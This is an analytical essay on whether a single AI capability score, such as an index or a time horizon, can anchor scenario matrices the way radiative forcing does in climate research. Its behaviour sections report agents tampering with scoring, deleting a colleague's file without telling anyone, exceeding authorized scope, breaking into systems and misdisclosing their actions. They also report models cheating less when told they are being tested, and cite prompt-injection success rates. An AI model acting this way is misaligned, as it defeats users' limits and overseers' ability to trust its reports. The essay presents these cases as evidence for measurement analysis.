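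Neither measure adds up the effects of separate causes, as radiative forcing does. The ECI puts results from different tests on one scale, but it does not separate the contributions of chips, data and algorithms to a model's score. Time horizons cannot be added together either, so two models with four-hour horizons are not equivalent to one with an eight-hour horizon. This limitation matters less for comparing finished scenarios than it did with compute, because both measures reflect better algorithms as well as larger training runs.

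A common metric must allow different routes to the same value, and both capability indices and time horizons do. GPT-5 probably scored higher than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and a scenario author could give two imaginary models the same score for quite different reasons.

The sufficiency condition is harder to meet. The general factor separates GPT-4 from GPT-6 Astra on almost any test, so one number can distinguish scenarios that are several years of progress apart. A single number is not reliable for gaps of two or three points, because the ranking can then depend on whether the tests are about software or mathematics.

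As for the known response, Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI into an expected score on each benchmark, and the ECI is also linked fairly closely to time horizons. How these measures translate into useful work is much less certain, as the results from OpenAI and Google show. Naam's gap of 33 to 41 times is larger than the ratio between a two-week task and a four-hour one.

The time horizon has an advantage over the ECI's points because an hour of work will still be an hour in 2035. But a label such as "one month" also needs the type of task, the success rate, the edition of the test and the rule for handling cheating. An ECI label needs the date of the estimate and the reference models.

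## Whether equal capability scores mean equal consequences

Two AI systems with the same capability score can have very different effects on the world. The score could still serve as a common metric, because radiative forcing does not determine human harm either. Climate researchers use radiative forcing only to work out how the climate responds, and use the SSPs to describe how vulnerable society is.

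### What an AI metric has to settle

In an AI scenario, what AI systems can do and how they behave in use correspond to the climate response. Behaviour matters because a system able to delete a company's files may or may not do so against instructions. The storyline can cover who has access to the systems, how many firms use them and which laws apply, just as an SSP covers population and incomes.

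Probability theory offers a precise way to state sufficiency, called conditional independence:

P(B | M, R) = P(B | M)

B is the systems' behaviour, meaning what they can and will do. M is their score on the metric, and R is everything else about how developers built them, such as the training data and methods. The vertical bar means "given". In words, someone who already knows the score learns nothing more about the systems' behaviour by finding out how developers built them.

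Suppose half of all systems with a score of 165 were trained with a method that leads them to exceed their instructions in 1% of tasks, and the other half with a method that leads them to do so in 9%. A reader who knows only a system's score would expect a rate of 5%, but one who also knows the training method would expect 1% or 9%. The score alone is therefore not sufficient to predict how often a system will exceed its instructions.

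A similar equation covers the consequences for society, Y, once the author has chosen a storyline, S:

P(Y | M, S, R) = P(Y | M, S)

Consequences may vary with the storyline, but if the score and storyline are fixed, further technical details should make little difference to the consequences. Radiative forcing meets this condition only approximately, so an AI metric could also miss small effects and still be useful.

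The table applies the test to four pairs of systems. Both systems in each pair have the same index score.

| Difference between the two systems | Where the difference belongs |
|---|---|
| One developer holds the model, or anyone can download it | Storyline |
| Firms adopt the model quickly or slowly | Storyline |
| The model stays within its instructions, or it does not | Technology, and the score misses it |
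| The model is cheap or costly to run | Partly technology, partly storyline |

### Who can use the model

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who misuse it. If anyone can download the model, the company loses that control. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so the scenario's storyline can account for the difference.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows that access can vary even for one model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The company planned to sell the model widely but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Scenario authors would have to choose whether to score the public version or the testers' version.

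Scenarios would also have to describe weaker models. GO-Science bases its capability axis on the most capable general-purpose systems, but its other axes cover a wider range of models because many people use cheaper systems that are behind the frontier. Two scenarios with the same frontier score could differ in how long the public waits for comparable models.

Downloadable (open-weight) models may also behave differently from those that companies host. Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, launched a public set of 17 benchmarks in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's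 closed Gemini 4 Argon.

These models come from different developers and differ in capability, so the result does not prove that releasing a model's weights makes it less secure. But if an author assumes that an open model is also easier to manipulate, only the difference in access belongs in the storyline.

### How quickly firms adopt the model

The frontier score at any date is a single number for the whole world, but countries and firms use AI to very different degrees. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in the programming language Python and applied it to more than 30 million commits (saved changes to code) by 160,097 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that the country's lead over others is shrinking. The 29%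 figure depends on the classifier's accuracy, and because it covers only Python code, it is weak evidence of how much hospitals or banks use AI.

Even where people adopt AI, output may rise much less than activity. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using records of when they used AI tools. Its matched event study, a method that compares people before and after a change with similar people who did not make it, found that autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative effect was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

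The gains shrank between writing code and releasing software. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the extra coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that production needs both. A standard formula from economics illustrates the effect, if one assumes that coding and human work such as review have equal weight:

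Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is output, A is the amount of coding and H is the human work, and all three start at 1. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If coding rises by 180%, A becomes 2.8 and output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by at most 26% unless people also did more of the other work.

The study is limited as evidence about causes because developers may start using an AI tool just as they begin a busy project, and matching cannot fully rule this out. Commits are also a loose measure of work, since an agent may save many small changes where a person would save one large one.

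Nonetheless, the results are a strong reason not to read a capability score as a forecast of output. They are a weaker objection to using the score to label a scenario's technology, because an author can describe review procedures and demand for software in the storyline. But part of the bottleneck may be technical. If people review AI-written code because it contains errors, code from a more reliable model would need less review even if the firm changed nothing else.

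A storyline also needs more than an adoption rate. In its 2026 scenarios, GO-Science separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs.

### Whether the model stays within its instructions

Suppose two models can both complete a week of programming work. When they lack permission to change a database, one stops and asks, while the other finds a password and makes the change anyway. A company using the second model faces more risk than one using the first, even if both have the same customers, staff and legal obligations. The capability score and the storyline are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk is evidence against the metric.

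Two recent models have similar capability scores but cheat at different rates. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi writes that Epoch AI's index puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "neck and neck". A test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and iAfrica reports a rate of 4.1% for Fable 5.2.

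*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

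Both rates are low, but they matter more in long projects. If a project consists of 50 such tasks and the chance of cheating is independent for each task, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 67% chance (0.992⁵⁰) of finishing without cheating. At 4.1%, the chance is 12% (0.959⁵⁰). Real projects will differ from the test, but the calculation shows how two models with nearly the same index score could need very different amounts of supervision.

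A release decision at OpenAI provides evidence. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it had shelved the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

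Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, but that OpenAI found it hard to encourage this persistence while keeping the model within its permitted scope. A model could therefore score higher on a benchmark that counts only finished tasks while becoming less safe to use.

This evidence is limited because the press accounts draw on a *Wall Street Journal* interview, give no failure rates and do not compare two models with equal index scores. The decision to shelve the model belongs to the storyline, since a less cautious company might have released it, but the behaviour that led to the decision is a property of the model.

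Capability does not seem to predict behaviour well enough to justify a single score. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. If they also cheated at a predictable rate, the capability score would be enough. But the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. Behaviour also changed unevenly between versions of Astra. GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor at staying within scope, while OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 on most alignment tests.

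Training methods offer a more plausible explanation. NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent models from learning unintended ways to earn a high reward. In the notation above, how carefully they design these tasks is part of R, and it affects behaviour even when M stays the same.

### What the model costs to run

Running costs depend on both technology and society. Suppose two models have the same score, but one needs 10¹⁸ FLOP for a task and the other 10²⁰. At the prices that Heim and Koessler use for training, the computation would cost about $0.70 for the first model and $70 for the second. A firm with $7,000 could run 10,000 tasks on the first or 100 on the second. Some uses, such as checking every email a large company receives, would make sense only with the cheaper model.

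The amount of computation per task is a technical property, but the price of that computation also depends on chip supply, electricity costs and competition. If an export ban tripled chip prices, the cheaper model's task would cost $2.10, even though the model had not changed. Customers also pay the developer's margin.

Speed is another technical property that a score may not reflect. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored higher, at 72.6% against 65.7%, but a reader could not tell from those scores that it was almost twice as fast.

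An author could include the technical part of the cost in the label by giving the score a model reaches with a fixed amount of computation per task, then specify the price of computation in the storyline. This would not require another axis, but benchmark organizations would have to report scores at agreed levels of computation.

### How many cells each remedy creates

Authors could address these problems with a second technical axis, a profile of several scores, or comparisons at fixed capability milestones. The table shows how many cells each design would have with five storylines, as in the climate matrix.

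| Design | Calculation | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| One score at four levels | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| One score plus three levels of behaviour | 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 |
| Profile of three scores, each at three levels | 3³ × 5 | 135 |
| Every combination of the OECD's nine indicators | 5⁹ × 5 | About 9.8 million |
| Four milestones | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| Four milestones, each with three possible periods of arrival | 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 |

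Researchers don't have to fill every cell, but more cells mean fewer studies in each one. If they publish 120 studies spread evenly over the matrix, each cell has six studies in a 20-cell design and two in a 60-cell design. With only two studies, a reviewer would find it harder to tell whether results in a cell agree.

### Adding an axis for behaviour

A behaviour axis would measure how reliably systems follow their users' intentions and limits. Three levels might be enough for scenarios. Scenario authors could apply them only at the two highest capability levels, because a weak agent can do less damage when it exceeds its instructions. The matrix would then have eight technical rows and 40 cells instead of 60.

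Such an axis would have to be narrower than the UK's security axis, which also covers misuse. Misuse depends partly on policing and on how well organizations protect themselves, so it should remain in the storyline.

Measuring behaviour is harder than choosing the levels. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security test, OpenAI built a new evaluation of whether models exceed their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by compromising software it depends on.

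OpenAI's test would put Astra above Sol on the behaviour axis, and the UK institute's would put it below. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results which suggest that a model may cheat less when told that it is in a test. A scenario author can avoid these measurement problems by stipulating how an imaginary model behaves, but readers could not reliably place today's models on the same axis.

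### Using a profile of several scores

A profile keeps information that a general score averages away, such as the difference between a model's abilities in software and mathematics. It could also report different kinds of behaviour separately. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon resisted hidden instructions best in Gray Swan's tests, but none of the seven models that cheated least came from Google. A developer worried about hostile websites might reasonably prefer a different model from one worried about falsified test results.

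For the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues keep profiles manageable by describing only four trajectories and eight variants out of nearly two million possible combinations of scores. Combining twelve such profiles with five storylines would make 60 cells, the same number as using a capability score with three levels of behaviour.

However, adding more capability scores does not solve the problem of models that exceed their instructions, and none of the OECD's nine indicators specifically measures this. A profile also lacks the convenience of an ordered scale, as the OECD's variants show. Profiles are therefore better suited to describing a scenario in detail than to labelling it.

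### Comparing scenarios at the same milestone

Authors could instead compare scenarios when they reach the same capability, much as impact researchers compare climate simulations at 2°C of warming, whatever the date. The milestone might be AI first completing month-long software projects with 80% success. If one scenario reaches it in 2028 and another in 2034, a researcher can compare employment or cybercrime in those two years, even though the scenarios disagree about the speed of progress.

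The design keeps the matrix at 20 cells, but one scenario can appear in several cells as it passes each milestone. Scenarios in which progress stalls would leave the cells for later milestones empty.

The date still matters, because a society that reaches the milestone in 2034 has had six more years to train workers and repair insecure software than one that reaches it in 2028. Dividing the scenarios into three arrival periods would preserve this information but increase the matrix to 60 cells. Authors could instead record the date beside each scenario, which would keep the matrix small.

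Rapid progress creates a more serious difficulty. Climate researchers can use a 20-year average to represent one warming level because the climate changes slowly. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, the tasks it can complete become 64 times longer in two years. Businesses might still be adjusting to one milestone when AI passes the next. Comparisons would work better for immediate effects, such as a new kind of cyberattack, than for slow ones, such as changes in what students choose to study.

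Separate scores for capability and behaviour would distinguish worlds that a single milestone combining the two would not. If the milestone were that AI completes month-long projects and exceeds its instructions in fewer than 1% of them, a world whose AI is too weak for the work would miss it. So would a much more dangerous world whose AI is highly capable but ignores its limits.

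## What separating technology from society would gain

AI researchers could vary capability and society one at a time, as climate researchers do with forcing and society. The small matrix here, invented for illustration, shows what they might learn.

### A matrix with nine cells

The rows are three levels of capability at the end of 2030, measured by the leading model's time horizon for software tasks at 80% success. The levels are 40 hours of full-time work (a week), 170 hours (a month) and 2,000 hours (a year). Cheating counts as failure. The example assumes that AI systems stay within their instructions equally often in every cell.

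The columns are three storylines:

- International cooperation: governments tell each other about security flaws in software, and companies sell AI across borders.
- Rivalry between blocs: two groups of countries restrict trade in chips and software, and their intelligence agencies keep newly found flaws secret.
- Concentrated private control: three companies run all the leading models and decide who can use them and at what price.

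None of the storylines includes new laws on employment or cybersecurity, so a researcher can add a law and measure the difference.

The first table fills the column for rivalry between blocs. All its figures are invented. Job losses are per 1,000 office jobs, and attacks are the number of hospitals that lose access to their computer systems each year.

| Capability | Jobs | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
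| 40 hours | Firms automate routine coding and paperwork (20 lost) | Criminals carry out familiar attacks faster (10 attacks) |
| 170 hours | AI completes whole projects, and firms hire fewer junior staff (60 lost) | AI finds new flaws, which stay secret and unrepaired (40 attacks) |
| 2,000 hours | Firms close entire departments (150 lost) | AI runs long campaigns against many hospitals at once (120 attacks) |

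Going from 40 to 170 hours eliminates another 40 jobs per 1,000 and adds 30 attacks. The trade barriers and the secrecy about flaws are the same at both levels, so these differences are the effect of more capable AI in one kind of society.

The second table fills the row for 170 hours.

| Storyline | Jobs | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| International cooperation | Firms automate quickly, but exports create some new work (45 lost) | Software makers learn of most flaws and repair them (15 attacks) |
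| Rivalry between blocs | Firms automate, and trade barriers limit new work (60 lost) | Flaws stay secret and unrepaired (40 attacks) |
| Concentrated private control | High prices restrict automation to large firms (30 lost) | The three companies block most criminals, but repairs are slow (25 attacks) |

With the same AI, rivalry leads to 25 more attacks than cooperation and 15 more job losses per 1,000. Private control has the fewest job losses and cooperation has the fewest attacks, so the storylines have no single order from best to worst.

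If the only two scenarios were cooperation at 40 hours and rivalry at 2,000 hours, readers could not tell how much of the difference came from the AI. The UK's Take-Off scenario has the same problem.

### Economic forecasts for three levels of AI

Researchers have already asked people to forecast the economy at stated levels of AI capability. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. They forecast the US economy first with no assumption about AI progress, and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.

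The three scenarios describe what AI can do. A capability counts only if an AI system is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could still delay its use.

The table shows parts of the definitions and the economists' forecasts. The forecasts are medians, except for the probabilities, which are averages. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in 2025.

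| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs AI can do | About half of those that take a person a day | Almost all that take up to five days | All, at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Clean up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
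| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Participation in 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output in 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% |

The slow and moderate growth figures for the 2040s come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and the moderate participation figure comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

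Participation in 2050 is forecast to be 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, which Karger and colleagues convert to roughly 10 million fewer people in the labour force. They caution that the two worlds would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap is not purely an effect of AI. The forecasts are also very uncertain. Under rapid progress, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentile estimates for 2050 are 45.5% and 61.0%.

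The survey specifies the technology but leaves each participant to imagine the society. One economist may have pictured rapid progress under strict regulation, and another under hardly any. Asking for each forecast under all three storylines would reduce this ambiguity but triple the number of conditional forecasts in a survey that already takes a working day.

The levels also depend on judgment. The 14% is the probability that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose the rapid scenario more often than the other two. A similar question caused confusion in another Forecasting Research Institute survey. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute had reported 23% as the probability of rapid progress, but the figure was the share of panellists that the average expert expected to choose that scenario. The institute corrected the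 wording. If a measured time horizon defined the levels, people could check which one AI had reached without asking a panel, provided they agreed on the test.

### Economic models with different inputs

Unlike climate research, AI has no settled community of modellers who take a shared metric as input and pass their results on to others. This is a serious objection to a common metric, because scenario authors could agree on one that nobody's model can use.

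Several economic models include AI capability, but in different units. GATE uses effective FLOP. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of the economy and financial system, uses an abstract capability level that grows at a constant rate. It has a separate parameter for how quickly firms adopt AI, so its structure already resembles the matrix.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the Chinese and US economies, sets an "AI capability scaling factor" at 0.20, meaning that mature AI makes resource use about 20% more efficient. The number draws on industry reports of gains ranging from 3–5% in sales to 20–45% in software engineering. Because it also already accounts for how widely firms use AI in practice, a researcher who combined it with a storyline about slow adoption would count the delay twice.

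The best reply to the objection is that modellers can use different variables if each team publishes the values in its own model that correspond to 40, 170 and 2,000 hours. The stress test, for example, could take its capability level from the row and its adoption speed from the storyline.

These conversions would be uncertain, since nobody has observed an economy with AI at the highest level. Conditional forecasts could temporarily substitute for a model, because an economist can estimate growth at a given level without writing equations that link hours to output. But such forecasts can be biased. Karger and colleagues suggest that their participants may have stayed too close to historical values, which the survey displayed prominently.

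### Comparing studies

Published forecasts of AI's economic effects differ greatly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes growth paths from several earlier studies. In one, AI boosts growth only modestly. In another, growth eventually settles at 18% a year, and in a third it reaches 30% or more by the end of the decade. An economy growing 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 34 years at the historical rate of 2.07%.

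A reader who sees only the growth rates cannot tell whether the forecasters expect different AI or different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues describe a case where much of the difference comes from assumptions about the AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, partly because he thinks it can't yet reliably automate most of the tasks it could affect. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth can keep accelerating. Karger and colleagues consider the two views partly compatible because they rely on similar economic mechanisms but assume very different levels of capability and adoption.

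If both studies had a capability label, a reviewer could put them in separate rows instead of treating them as rival answers to one question. The lack of a modelling community matters little here, because reviewers can label studies after publication. But the labels would often be approximate. A study that assumes AI can do a certain share of tasks gives no time horizon, so two reviewers might place it in different rows unless they had agreed on how to convert task shares to time horizons.

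### Dividing the work between specialists

If researchers agreed on a set of levels, a labour economist could study hiring at 170 hours while a security researcher studied attacks on hospitals at the same level. Neither would have to predict chip production or the date when AI reaches 170 hours. A third researcher could later combine their results, as long as both had used the same storyline.

Specialists find this harder when a scenario is a single connected story. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. Participants worked with four scenarios for 2030, based on how fast AI takes off, how many developers lead, and whether developers and countries cooperate. In one group's story, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians, the public outcry leads to a treaty that bans training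 runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and China joins to regain access to chips.

The story clearly shows how one event could cause another. But a security researcher who wanted to know what the same AI would do in a hostile world would have to rewrite the story, because the attack leads to the treaty, which leads to the limit on training.

Of all the gains, dividing the work depends most on downstream modellers. The economist and the security researcher can use the same levels today, but they still need methods for estimating how a level of 170 hours would affect hiring decisions or attacks. For now, a common metric would mainly help small groups that agree to cooperate. Van Vuuren and colleagues hoped that developing shared scenarios could itself prompt interdisciplinary research questions. Shared levels might similarly encourage AI modellers to work together, though climate research already had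 established modelling teams.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

If one economist expects 2.5% growth and another expects 4%, they may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI does to an economy. Tom Cunningham, whose 2025 analysis Karger and colleagues cite, concluded that such disagreements are mainly about AI's capabilities. The survey's conditional forecasts make it possible to test that claim.

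Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts. They divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into four parts. The table shows the result for GDP growth from 2025 to 2029.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
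| Each economist's uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects accounts for about 50 times as much of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts as disagreement about AI progress does. A quarter of the economists give rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. If two economists at these quartiles otherwise accepted the survey's median forecasts, their expected growth rates would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Growth forecasts for the rapid scenario vary much more, with the middle half between 2.9% and 4.5%.

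This is good evidence that these economists disagree mostly about effects, but it does not settle the dispute with Cunningham. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so an economist who expects AI to be slightly better than people and one who expects it to be vastly better could both be thinking of rapid progress. Their disagreement about technology would then look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was limited, because participants' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

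A numerical metric would reduce the ambiguity. If the question specified 2,000 hours, neither economist could assume a weaker or stronger system, at least for software. The storylines could then help explain the remaining 16.1%. If the forecasts moved closer together once everyone assumed the same trade rules and adoption, much of the disagreement must have been about institutions. If they did not, the economists probably disagree about how an economy responds even under the same institutions.

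This gain needs no downstream models, only people who are willing to forecast under stated conditions.

### Testing a policy at several levels of AI

Governments have to choose policies before they know how capable AI will be. Karger and colleagues asked participants to estimate the effects of six policies in 2030, first with no assumption about AI and then under rapid progress. One policy would give workers displaced by automation up to $25,000 a year for up to two years of retraining. The median economist expected it to raise labor force participation by 0.5 percentage points with no assumption about AI. Under rapid progress, the median estimate was 1 point, or about 2.76 million people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

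A basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax, would lower participation by about 2 points in both cases. Retraining thus looks more useful if AI advances quickly, while the expected drop in participation from a basic income hardly depends on AI. These are expert guesses about untried programmes, and several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with very rapid automation.

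Testing a policy against technology alone can miss society's influence. Suppose a government in the illustrative matrix requires software makers to repair any reported flaw within a week. The figures are again invented.

| Cell | Attacks without the law | Attacks with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry, 40 hours | 10 | 5 |
| Rivalry, 170 hours | 40 | 32 |
| Rivalry, 2,000 hours | 120 | 114 |
| Cooperation, 170 hours | 15 | 5 |

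Under rivalry, the law prevents half of the attacks at 40 hours but only 5% at 2,000 hours, because AI finds new flaws faster than companies can repair old ones. At 170 hours, it prevents two-thirds of the attacks under cooperation and a fifth under rivalry, where intelligence agencies report few of the flaws they find. A government that expects rivalry would have to persuade its agencies to report flaws or look for a defence that does not depend on reporting.

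For this kind of test, a matrix has to be small enough for a researcher to check every combination, as it is with nine cells. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, describes a paper by Hua and Belfield on whether the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their technical variables, such as the speed of development, and non-technical ones, such as the number of developers, have 486 possible combinations, so they mostly examined the variables one at a time. A researcher using that method on the repair law would have found that it weakens as AI improves and works better under cooperation, but not whether cooperation still helps at 2,000 hours.

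Without established models, the entries in those cells would come from expert judgment or from separate studies that may be inconsistent with each other. Governments already rely on expert judgment when they choose policies, and experts filling in the matrix would at least have to state which AI and which society they have in mind. The matrix would be less suitable for comparing costs and benefits precisely, because that requires models that treat every cell the same way.

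## What separating technology from society would hide

The nine-cell matrix works only if every storyline can be combined with every level of capability, which is doubtful for AI. Society funds AI, regulates it and reacts to its accidents, and AI in turn changes how much money, labour and political support its developers have. Three feedbacks matter most here: revenue and investment pay for computing power, AI speeds up AI research, and incidents and policy slow development.

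### Revenue and investment pay for compute

More capable models attract more customers, whose payments buy chips for the next models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this loop at two scales. In the whole economy, AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for chips, as in GATE. A single company can also buy more chips as soon as its revenue rises, long before AI has a visible effect on GDP. The paper describes the second loop as clearly under way and cites an estimate that revenue has grown about threefold a year.

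Most of the developers' money comes from investors, who invest based on what they expect AI to earn, so spending can change as quickly as those expectations. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than the year before.

Scenario writers already include this loop. In Slow Burn, GO-Science imagines that the AI market falls in 2028 and developers then put more effort into selling existing models. The Centre for Future Generations derives the growth of training compute from each storyline. Compute initially grows 2.5 times a year in The Plateau and 3.5 times a year in Take-off. If neither rate slowed, it would grow 39-fold and 150-fold over four years. In one ending of Big AI, companies turn to commercial products and training compute grows more slowly. An author who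 labelled these scenarios by training compute would be using a number that the storyline had largely determined.

### Fivefold growth on a flat budget

Suppose one row of a matrix has training compute growing fivefold a year for four years, or 625-fold in all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth of four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the row roughly continues the trend. One column is a society where investors have lost interest in AI and spending on training stays flat.

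Training compute can then grow only as chips get cheaper. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the price of an operation falls tenfold in about seven years, so a fixed budget buys about 1.39 times as much compute each year, or 3.7 times as much after four years. The row requires 168 times that amount.

| Assumption | Growth over four years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth every year (the row) | 625-fold | None |
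| AI chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, and the largest run keeps its share | 119-fold | 5-fold |
| Flat spending and cheaper chips | 3.7-fold | 168-fold |
| Flat spending, cheaper chips and all research compute in one run | 37-fold | 17-fold |

The growth of chip supply in the second line also comes from the paper. The last line uses the paper's figure for OpenAI in 2024, when final training runs took about 10% of the company's research compute. Putting all the research compute into one run would give a one-time tenfold gain but leave nothing for experiments.

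To fill the cell, a developer would have to spend 168 times as much on its largest run. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, so the run at the end of the four years would cost about $12 billion, even with cheaper chips. A society would spend this much only if it were still interested in AI.

The cell is therefore empty if the rows are labeled by training compute. If they are labeled by effective compute or a capability score, better algorithms might fill it. The yearly gain from algorithms would have to be 3.6 times what the row already assumes, or about elevenfold if the row assumes threefold. That is close to Epoch AI's best guess for current progress, so the required rate alone does not rule this out. But a flat budget would probably slow algorithmic progress too, since some of the largest past gains depended on growing compute.

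### AI speeds up AI research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then used chatbots for short pieces of it. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents could write and edit whole files. Better models thus help produce better algorithms, which make the next models more capable.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

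r × p × c > 1

Here r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. The paper puts both at about threefold a year, so r is about 1. The proportional gain in research productivity from each additional ECI point is p, and c is the number of ECI points that better algorithms add, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The condition holds if p is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

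The paper's rough estimate of p since the launch of coding agents is 9%. That makes the product about 0.59, so the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though the paper reports signs that it is getting stronger.

Separability can fail well below that threshold. If each improvement leads to another 0.59 times as large, and so on, the total effect is 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 times the original improvement. Suppose developers can recruit researchers from abroad in one storyline, but borders are closed in another. The direct effect on algorithms might be modest, but this feedback would more than double it in the long run, and the two societies would move towards different rows.

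The 9% estimate is weak evidence because it depends on engineers' self-reported productivity. In a METR survey that the paper cites, technical workers reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains, while Anthropic reported roughly fourfold gains for Claude Mythos Preview. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They think an acceleration could fade for several reasons, such as a shortage of data or compute, but they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

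Anthropic has published its own index of how much AI contributes to its research. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that the share was 26%, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The share of work is also a poor measure of speed. If AI made 26% of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only 1.3 times faster.

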